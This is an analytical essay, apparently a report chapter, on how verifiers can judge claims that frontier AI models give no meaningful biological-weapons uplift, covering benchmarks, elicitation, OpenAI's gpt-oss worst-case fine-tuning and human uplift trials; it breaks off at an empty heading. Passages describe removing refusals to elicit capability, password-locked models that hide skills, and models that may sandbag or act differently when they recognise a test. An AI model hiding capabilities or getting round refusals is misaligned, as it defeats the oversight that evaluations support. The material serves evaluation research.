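Red teams inevitably miss things, so Clymer and colleagues want a *margin of safety*. Testers can estimate this margin by giving the model easier versions or separate parts of the dangerous task. If two models both fail the full task, one that fails even the easiest of five versions is further from danger than one that fails only the hardest.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the argument in detail for computer attacks. They begin with risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They say developers should test at least the easiest risk models, meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, because an AI that can't help with those is unlikely to be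 a serious concern in the others. This makes the claim much easier to test, since developers can check a short list of easy routes instead of every possible one.

The template's proxy tasks are puzzles in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string. Each set of puzzles has a cut-off, the score that would mean a non-expert with the model could do as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. To choose the cut-off, testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices do with only a search engine. Goemans and colleagues warn that the shortage of reliable data on people makes inability arguments less credible.

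The template also lists *defeaters*, reasons the argument might fail, and suggests remedies. Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on, so outsiders should check the choice. The list of risk models may leave out secret attack methods unless the developer works with national cybersecurity authorities. A government may have better training data than the testers and get more out of the model, so the template recommends setting the cut-off low enough that this extra performance would still fall short of real danger.

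This reasoning covers only familiar kinds of attack. Nobody can list the easiest routes to an attack unlike any earlier one, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for withdrawing the model quickly. That matters for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Discovering a new pathogen only after it has been used is harder for a developer to accept than discovering a new computer attack after it happens.

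### The same argument for biology

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives people with an undergraduate science degree less than 10 percentage points of uplift in making a known biological weapon. The argument would need six premises, and a verifier would have to check each one.

1. The threat model includes the easiest routes open to these users. The verifier needs to know who drew up the list, what they left out and why, and whether anyone with access to secret intelligence has looked at it.
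2. Every route on the list passes through a certain stage, such as a period of hands-on laboratory work, that these users can't get through with their other resources. The verifier should look for ways around it, such as a company that sells the service or a friend with the right training.
3. A model able to help with that stage would pass the proxy tasks. The verifier should ask for evidence that people who are good at the real work do well on the tasks, and that people who are bad at it don't.
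4. The testers drew out the model's best performance, which takes enough effort to change the result of a test.
5. The model's scores are below a cut-off that somebody fixed beforehand, with room to spare. The verifier should look at the upper end of the confidence interval and at the easier versions of the tasks.
6. The model will stay below the cut-off for as long as the attestation lasts, in spite of new prompts, new tools and further training.

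Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as simply true, and suggest attaching probabilities instead. If a verifier is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and the doubts are independent, they can be only 74% sure that all six are true. At 99% each, the figure is 94%. These figures show how much confidence the argument alone can support. The probability that the model is harmless could be higher, because it could be harmless even if a premise is false.

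The developer's withheld test results would help the verifier mainly with the fourth and fifth premises. The first three concern attackers, laboratories and the relation between a test and real work, and a company's private files may contain little about them. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk that all developers could share, but found too little evidence to support one.

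Reviewers may also overlook a threat that the developer left out, because they spend their time checking the ones it listed. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" explaining why the model might be dangerous, which reviewers would read alongside the developer's safety case.

Developers sometimes use a looser version of the third premise. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an inability case based on tasks the company believes are closely correlated with dangerous capabilities. A correlation found in past models may not hold in a new one. If a developer removes the facts a quiz tests from the training data, the score will fall, but the model may still be good at laboratory troubleshooting. A verifier must therefore determine whether a low score reflects general weakness or a gap the developer made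 on purpose.

### When the argument is easy to make

The argument is easy to make when a model is far below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues use the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If a model does no better than guessing on undergraduate biology questions, the verifier doesn't need to know which stage of an attack is hardest, because the model would be little help at any of them. Elicitation doesn't need to be perfect either, because the testers could miss a good deal of the model's ability without changing the conclusion. After a few days of cheap tests, an outside body could reasonably certify that such a model gives no meaningful uplift, and refusing would be too cautious.

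Developers of leading models were in this position until 2025. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as saying that it could clearly rule out the relevant risks for every model before Claude Opus 4.

Clymer and colleagues foresaw that this would end and rated the argument potentially strong but weak in scalability, meaning it stops working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for the same reason. Supporters of safety cases do not regard an inability argument as sufficient today either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one but does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

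An inability argument can still support narrower claims about strong models. Anthropic in effect made one about expert teams when it ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 because of weaknesses the model shared with Mythos 5.1. Anyone verifying such a claim has to check that expert teams need what the model lacks and can't supply it themselves.

### What developers' biology tests measure

Ho and Berg examined the published biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. They defined a benchmark as a set of closed-ended questions that a computer can grade. Four of Anthropic's ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4 were benchmarks, as were two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic also ran trials with people and had experts probe the model. Meta gave almost no details of its tests, and the researchers found no published results from xAI, Mistral,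 Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The three public benchmarks that came up most often would go in different rows of the table. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) asks multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and Ho and Berg thought many of them resembled a science quiz. LAB-Bench covers general research skills, including the error-spotting exercise that attackers wouldn't need. The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems whose answers shouldn't be available online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg considered this test by far the most informative of the three, but a model can do well on it without anyone doing laboratory work.

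Ho and Berg concluded that a poor score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a good score is highly ambiguous. Together, the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they could not rule it out either. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution.

Many of the tests had no published cut-off, which the fifth premise of an inability argument requires. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified clear thresholds for individual evaluations. Anthropic had, but one of its thresholds was puzzling. In its trial of weapons planning, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company appeared to treat a fivefold improvement, or 125%, as the mark of significant additional risk. Unless the scale went above 100%, no model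 could have reached that level, so a verifier would have learned nothing by confirming that the result was below it.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, that most existing benchmarks check whether a model gives the right answer but not whether a search engine would have given it too, so a pass may not indicate any uplift. The benchmarks also treat all attackers as equally capable and neglect the non-biological parts of an attack. Test writers tend to avoid the organisms traditionally associated with biological warfare, which may misrepresent what a model can do with them. A failure on a harmless stand-in might therefore be less reassuring than it looks.

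*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) defends measuring knowledge against the objection that equipment and materials are the true bottleneck. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen that bottleneck, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. These are good reasons to keep measuring knowledge and to worry when a model has it, but a high score on the benchmark doesn't measure uplift.

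### What happens when models pass everything

A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Ho and Berg found that most public biology benchmarks had become saturated within about two years. People also use the word in a different sense, for a test on which models outscore experts. Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated in 2025 because models had passed the expert baseline, but the best score at the time was 43.8%.

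In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on one test, higher than every expert who had taken it. On three newer SecureBio tests, covering molecular biology, dangerous human pathogens and very rare expert knowledge, the model scored between 53% and 65%, again beating every expert except one who had answered only two questions. The model could still improve considerably on all four tests, but there was no human score left to compare it with. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) had already described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" and said that measuring abilities beyond those of experts would require new tools.

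A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model is safe, but leading models no longer get low scores on easy tests. Researchers can write harder tests, and models may fail them for a while. But if most experts also fail a test, a model's failure is weak evidence that it can't help a novice. So as models improve, their remaining failures tend to be on the tasks where failure is least reassuring. The older, easier tests are still useful for clearing small or weak models.

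Harder tests can show which weaknesses a model still has. RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed benchmark results with item response theory, a statistical method for estimating how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Many tasks were no longer informative, but others still distinguished between models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real risks. If a model fails tasks like these, a verifier would also need to establish that an attacker couldn't succeed without overcoming those weaknesses.

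### How far a score is from a risk

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, evaluations of models, trials that measure whether people do better at real laboratory work with AI, and actual attacks or near misses. Even an attack or near miss might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to work out whether the attacker needed the model. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again, while a large laboratory trial costs millions. SecureBio doubts that researchers can repeat such trials for every new model.

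The ranking is based on how convincingly each kind of evidence would show that AI increases the risk, and the order may differ for evidence of safety. A model failing a basic biology quiz by a wide margin is more reassuring than a ten-person laboratory trial that finds no difference. SecureBio accepts that evaluations can rule out capabilities if the testers elicited them properly, but considers a mistaken rule-out much worse than a mistaken alarm.

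An evaluation can overstate or understate a model's capability, and understatement is the danger for a verifier considering a reassuring result. A score will be too high if answers have leaked into the model's training data, and too low if the testers gave the model poor tools. SecureBio also worries that developers could hold down performance on a known test while the underlying capability grows, since a high score can now oblige them to add safeguards.

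SecureBio proposes to connect evaluations with trials by finding "correlates of uplift", a term modeled on vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured signs of immunity to predict protection. For example, if a trial showed that a model repeatedly failed to warn novices about a certain laboratory mistake, researchers could write a quick test of that problem and give it to the next model. If scores on such tests predicted how much people gained in trials, a verifier would have real support for the third premise. But a test validated on one generation of models could still give wrong predictions for the next, and one trial would provide few data points.

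Nobody yet knows how benchmark scores relate to real-world risk well enough to turn a score into an amount of risk. *2025 in Review*, from SecureBio, reports that all the leading developers have cited SecureBio's benchmarks in their published safety documents, but it calls how scores translate to real-world risk an open question. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, published a review of the field in August 2026, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. It deals mostly with what the tests measure, how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk, and what work remains to connect the two.

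### Whether hands-on skill is a barrier

Many arguments that a model gives no meaningful uplift rely on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to put into words. If laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can learn from text, a chatbot can't teach them, and a novice will fail however good its answers are. This would supply the second premise of an inability argument, that every laboratory route requires a stage the model can't help with.

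Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025) that safety assessments relying on this premise may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and whom their June 2025 preprint describes as having no formal expertise. They also review past efforts to document how researchers construct viruses, and identify "elements of success" that a language model can put into words. They then talked with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance through a demanding virology procedure, which they consider applicable to other viruses.

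The Norwegian case is good evidence that a lack of training doesn't stop everyone. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the man succeeded in 2011 without a language model, and chemistry may be a poor guide to work with living material. The conversations show that models could give accurate instructions, but not that a novice could follow them. Still, Brent and McKelvey need only one determined exception, not proof that most novices would succeed, to refute a verifier's claim that nobody can acquire the necessary skills from text. Rare exceptions would not refute a claim that science graduates gain less than 10 percentage points on average.

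Others think the barrier is real. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship and that reading cannot replace it. Delicate procedures depend partly on a trained sense of how things should feel and look. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, adds that assessments overrate knowledge that can be written down and underrate how hard it is to fit the stages of a weapons project together. If that is correct, a model could pass a separate test for every stage and still leave its user unable to finish the project.

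Ho and Berg take a position in between. They agree that written tests don't measure physical skill and that existing evaluations barely assess access to laboratories and equipment, but they note that expert virologists don't seem to treat physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge is also a matter of judgment, such as recognising why an experiment has gone wrong, and the Virology Capabilities Test suggests that models are now good at this. A verifier therefore shouldn't accept "tacit knowledge" as a single barrier, but should ask which skill the developer means, whether the model can describe it, and how long a motivated person would take to learn it by practice.

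Answering the last of these questions takes evidence from people working at laboratory benches, as in the 2025 trial with 153 novices. Tests of a model can't supply it, because the barrier depends on the user's hands-on skill and surroundings. The barrier could also weaken without any change to the model if automated equipment or commercial services took over the difficult handwork. It protects only against people who lack the skill, and the well-funded team of recent PhDs in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold would already have it. A verifier therefore can't rely on this barrier to certify that a model gives such a team no meaningful help.

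## How the effort put into testing changes the result

A model can fail a well-chosen task because the testers did not bring out its full ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights the company was about to publish. The release version scored zero on a set of written questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and made it better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

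### What testers can change

Refusals are easy to spot, and testers can get around them by disguising the request, asking repeatedly and discarding the refusals, or training the model to comply. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe prompts until it refused almost none of them, and its scores on general benchmarks held up. Testers who leave refusals in place are measuring the model's safeguards. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, which the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative published in August 2026, warns that a test of safeguards is not evidence that the underlying model lacks the capability.

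Testers can also let the model reason for longer. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them break up a problem and correct mistakes. A setting controls how much they write. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores at low, medium and high settings, with and without tools. These are some of the results for the larger model.

| Test | Low reasoning, no tools | High reasoning, no tools | High reasoning, with tools |
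|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 5.2% | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4% | 92.5% | 97.9% |

On HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, more reasoning raised the score only from 53.0% to 57.6%. Because the gain varies so much between tests, a verifier with a score from the low setting has to rerun the test at a higher one and can't just add a standard correction.

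Evaluators don't always report a model's reasoning setting. The NTI group points out that choosing "high" instead of "max" can change the score without any change to the model. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5% at the high setting, while the larger gpt-oss model scored 67.1% at the low one. A reader who didn't know the settings would conclude that the smaller model was better at science, but it scored almost nine points lower when both were set to high.

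NTI runs the working group with Concordia AI, and its participants come from organisations that test models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They plan to produce a common reporting template and to work out which settings two tests must share for their scores to be comparable. Members may discuss only public information, and the group will not certify models. It could therefore improve what verifiers disclose, but it can't check anyone's withheld evidence.

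The easiest way for a tester to get better results from a model is to improve the prompt, for example by including a few solved examples or asking the model to work step by step. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to compare the gains from such techniques on one scale by estimating how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. A technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as training with five times the computing power would.

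Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Showing a model solved examples produced a gain of more than 26 on one language benchmark, and having it reason step by step produced more than 9 on many. Training a model to use a web browser produced more than 13 on a set of factual questions. Techniques that required further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Davidson and colleagues took all these figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The benchmarks covered subjects such as language, mathematics and programming, not weapons, and a gain of 20 on one of them does not make a model 20 times better in general.

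Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason at length and browse the web before release, so a tester who asks it to think step by step may gain little. When Wallace and colleagues tried three additional methods on hacking tasks, none added more than four percentage points. A verifier shouldn't assume that the large gains of 2023 are still available, or that none remain.

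Tools help when a model knows how to approach a question but lacks a fact. LitQA2, part of the LAB-Bench biology benchmark, asks questions that usually require a particular scientific paper. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tests several models from memory and then with a tool that searches a library of papers. Search "dramatically lifts performance", and LitQA2 was the only evaluation in that comparison on which at least one model matched or beat human experts. However, the library contained every paper the questions were based on, which made searching easier than it would be on the open web.

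*LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, also reports results with and without tools, mainly web search and code execution. Models scored 26% to 46% lower on it than on the matching parts of the original. The paper attributes the drop to open-ended answers and more realistic settings, so a test's format can hide as much of a model's ability as the lack of a tool can. Besides providing tools, a tester can use scaffolding to turn the model into an agent that works through many steps, as in the Project Naptime experiments.

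Repeated attempts can also turn a failure into a success. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give over 99%. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less than this. Wallace and colleagues allow for this by replacing the number of attempts, *k*, with *k* raised to a power α, which they estimate from the data. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the chance of at least one success is again 40%. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles.

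Extra attempts help only someone who can recognise a success. A hacker finds out quickly whether a break-in worked. A novice with a hundred different answers to a laboratory problem might need weeks of experiments to find the right one, while an experienced biologist could rule out most of them by reading them. Testers who count a task as solved if any of a hundred answers is correct therefore assume a fairly expert user.

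The most expensive way to raise a model's score is to train it further on the subject of the test, which requires access to its weights or to a training service.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues used nearly all of these methods together. Once OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it would not be able to withdraw the model or stop people from modifying it, so the researchers wanted to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant biological data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

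OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and let it browse the web as it worked. The training material included public biology datasets, OpenAI's own datasets and examples that taught it not to refuse. Early experiments had shown that the model trailed human experts most at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert mistakes into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. They used the highest reasoning setting throughout.

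They then compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with three open-weight models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

After targeted retraining, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI's model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss, puts o3 ahead on the tacit-knowledge test too. The retrained model also remained below the expert baseline of 54% on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Most of the improvement in biology came from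 removing refusals and adding the browser, which suggests that an attacker could get much of it without specialised data.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach its High capability threshold even after this training, and that it would add little to what attackers could already get from other open models. The second conclusion is fairly reliable, because the researchers did not retrain the other models and so probably underestimated what they could do. But Wallace and colleagues warn that small gains from successive releases could still add up and bring open models past the threshold.

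Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, examined the method. They read an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and spent an hour asking the researchers questions. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025) made 17 of them, under rules that excluded anything OpenAI could not do within 14 business days. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed its six most urgent requests, including better training data for ProtocolQA and a separate count of refusals.

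OpenAI did least well at meeting the request for clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. METR had been asked to judge only whether OpenAI had explained the criteria clearly and elicited the evidence properly, not whether the criteria were valid.

The missing criteria matter because so much depended on ProtocolQA. According to METR, it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. It comes from LAB-Bench and is the kind of error-spotting exercise that Ho and Berg doubted an attacker would need. The reviewers recommended dropping it from the threshold. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap, and added a new test based on 52 protocols that experts had used themselves and that nobody could find online. All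 the models scored below the new test's threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. This is better evidence than ProtocolQA because the models could not look up the answers.

Other developers could reasonably copy the elicitation. Wallace and colleagues specified an attacker and a budget, used methods more powerful than most attackers have, and listed possible shortcomings: small training sets, simple tools, and no attempt to restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study is much weaker as evidence for ruling out the risk completely. It did not measure uplift in people, and its main reassurance, that gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment about o3. Wallace and colleagues say that they were not making a final determination of risk.

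### When to stop trying

Testers can always try one more prompt or train for another week, so a natural place to stop is where extra effort no longer raises the score. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer each question of the tacit-knowledge test many times and took the most common answer. Adding more votes did not raise the score, and they concluded that voting was not an effective way to elicit more from the model.

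That conclusion holds for voting, but it doesn't extend to other uses of repeated attempts. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The wrong answer becomes more likely to win as testers collect more votes. But ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer at least once, and a user with some expertise might recognise it. The voting curve would be flat or falling even though the model often produced the right answer.

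A plateau in scores is therefore evidence about the methods that produced it. Someone who only reworded prompts for GPT-4 Turbo might have seen its hacking score level off low and stopped, unaware that better scaffolding could raise it. A plateau is more convincing when different kinds of methods, such as prompting, tools and further training, all level off at about the same score. Even then, it covers only methods that existed at the time. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protections start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

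Scores often keep rising as testers put in more effort. OpenAI reports that on most tasks the accuracy of gpt-oss rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the length of its reasoning. On a curve like that, each doubling of effort raises the score by about the same amount, so the score at which testers stop depends on their budget. They should report that score as a lower bound and show the curve. METR had asked OpenAI for curves of performance against effort, but the company published a curve for only one biology test.

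Whoever decides when to stop testing can influence the result. A developer hoping to release a model can stop early, and a critic can always demand another method. The remedy is to agree on a list of methods, a budget and a stopping rule before testing begins. For example, the testers might stop once three methods, each tried by a different person, have each added less than two points to the score. The attestation could then list the methods that failed to raise the score above the cut-off and how much was spent on them.

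Trying many methods can also inflate a score, because testers may fit their prompts to quirks of the questions. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends developing prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for development and the rest for the final test. It also asks testers to record the settings they tried and discarded. A verifier could use these records to see whether the testers stopped because they had run out of ideas or because they had the result they wanted.

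### Checking that the testers could have succeeded

The kind of positive control that Kaur recommends requires a model that has the capability but doesn't readily show it, and few natural examples are known. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a way to make such a model. The researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance through further training without the password, and measured how much they recovered.

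A verifier could check a developer's testers by giving them several models, some with a hidden but harmless biological skill and some without, and asking which ones have it. If the testers missed the skill, their negative result on the real model would deserve little weight. The models without the skill would show how often the testers raise false alarms.

Testers need many controls to show that their sensitivity is high. If they recover the skill in ten models out of ten, the verifier can be 95% confident only that their true success rate is above about 74%. Showing that it is above 95% would take 59 successes out of 59. In the earlier example with even starting odds, a sensitivity of 95% brought the chance that a model is dangerous down to 5%. Few testing teams would do this many tests for every new model, though they could accumulate results over several years if their methods stayed much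 the same.

A password lock is also artificial. Further training might easily remove the lock but fail to bring out an ability that is hidden because the model has never had to combine certain pieces of knowledge. A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test. Testers need to pass a positive control before others can have confidence in them, but passing doesn't prove that they would find everything.

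The tests need a control too, because even a perfectly elicited dangerous model could fail them if they are too hard. In 2025, OpenAI could have used ChatGPT Agent, another of its models, which it was already treating as High in biology. If ChatGPT Agent had clearly passed the tests that gpt-oss failed, those failures would have been stronger evidence that gpt-oss was below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues instead compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI believed to be below that threshold, so the comparison could not show whether the tests would detect a model above it.

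### Whether this asks too much

Developers can reply that maximum elicitation measures a level of capability no real attacker would reach. Hardly any criminal has OpenAI's training software and millions of dollars of computing. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Trials with people also suggest that novices often fail to get information a model could already give them. On this view, if a model becomes dangerous only after a world-class team has retrained it, we learn little about ordinary misuse.

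The reply is right about positive results. If gpt-oss had passed every test after its retraining, OpenAI would have learned what a very capable attacker could do, but little about what an undergraduate with a laptop could do. A developer that treated the two as the same might needlessly restrict useful biological research. But excess effort helps when the aim is to rule out a risk, because it puts testers ahead of the attacker, as Barnett and Thiergart's exception for misuse requires. The remaining objection is about cost and what the developer should conclude when the strongest testers succeed.

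The UK government's AI Security Institute deals with this by matching elicitation to the attacker. According to its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, attackers differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their computing resources, and their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. Testers can use these differences to report several results for one model. Plain prompts and standard tools might represent a novice, while expert prompts and a custom agent might represent a trained biologist with a programmer's help.

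The institute also gives its researchers a checklist that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot, looking for gross failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. Its researchers share negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The institute admits that elicitation is still partly a craft and that methods often transfer poorly between models or tasks. Two competent teams could therefore follow the same checklist and reach different scores.

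Matching the testing effort to attackers' skill requires some care, because attackers don't have to do all the elicitation themselves. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Once one skilled person has removed a model's refusals or trained it on biology and put the result online, a novice can download it. For an open-weight model, the relevant skill is therefore that of the best person willing to share their work. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers train the model, attackers are limited to prompts, tools and repeated attempts, unless somebody steals the weights.

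The expert team in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has a budget of roughly the same scale as the one Wallace and colleagues assumed. Such a team could realistically use expert prompting and custom agents, so a verifier who accepted testing with less effort would only rule out help to a weaker attacker than the threshold describes.

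## What trials with novices and experts show

Trials with people measure uplift directly, but the answer depends heavily on who the participants are, as two trials published in January 2024 showed.

### RAND's attack-planning exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of researchers play attackers. Each team of three had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". Both models dated from the summer of 2023, and RAND did not name them.

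Four experts in biology and four in security marked the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave preliminary marks, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and gave final marks. The researchers combined the biological and operational marks by taking the square root of their product, which gives plans with uneven marks a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, marks of 1 and 9 combine to 3 instead of 5.

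Plans from teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and plans from teams that also had a model scored 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, and neither difference was significant. No plan came close to the satisfactory range, which started at 7.

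In their key findings, Mouton and colleagues treated these results as ruling out a capability, writing that planning a biological attack was beyond current models. Near the end of the report, they gave the usual caution about a null result, that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

The published scores support a position between the two. They imply that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. If RAND had decided beforehand that only a gain of a full point would matter, it could have claimed to rule out such a gain for teams like these. But that interval combines two models, one of which did poorly. For LLM A alone, the interval runs from 1.8 points worse to 2.0 points better. A real attacker would try to use the more helpful model, and the data on LLM A are compatible with a gain that would raise the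 average plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

LLM A also refused many detailed questions, and most of its users said they had gone back to ordinary searching. The exercise therefore partly tested that model's safeguards, and RAND did not test any model without safeguards.

With so few teams, one unusual group could also change the result. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and received the lowest score of the four internet-only teams. Without that scenario, the teams with models scored nearly 0.6 points worse on average than the internet-only teams, rather than 0.2 points worse.

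Three extra teams gave the clearest sign that a team's members affected its results. Two of these teams used LLM B in the same scenario as one of the regular teams.

| Team using LLM B in the same scenario | Score |
|---|---|
| Operational experience, but little knowledge of biology or language models | 1.25 |
| Regular mixed team | 3.24 |
| Expert users of language models, without biological or operational experience | 5.24 |

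The highest score among the 15 plans is somewhat inflated. Only four experts marked that plan, and it didn't go through the discussion that lowered the other teams' marks by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues also found that the team's score owed less to its skill with the model than to its careful reading and good understanding of the published research. They concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

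This shows that people's abilities affect how good their plans are, but not that those abilities affect uplift. None of the three extra teams had a counterpart working with the internet alone, so nobody knows what they would have scored without the model.

### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people working individually. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use GPT-4 as well.

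Participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each broad stage of creating a biological threat. Experts graded the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks.

GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. It made no clear difference to innovation, time or perceived difficulty. OpenAI reported that none of the differences were statistically significant and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The measured averages don't justify "at most", because the true gain could have been well above 0.88 points. OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

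Experts apparently gained over three times as much accuracy as students (0.88 versus 0.25), but the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. The gap in accuracy gains could therefore reflect the experts' training, the refusals or chance. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from their results.

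The marking scheme may have hidden some of GPT-4's help. Walsh (2024) points out that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 helped mainly with later steps, accuracy scores would often not show it.

### Marcus's objection

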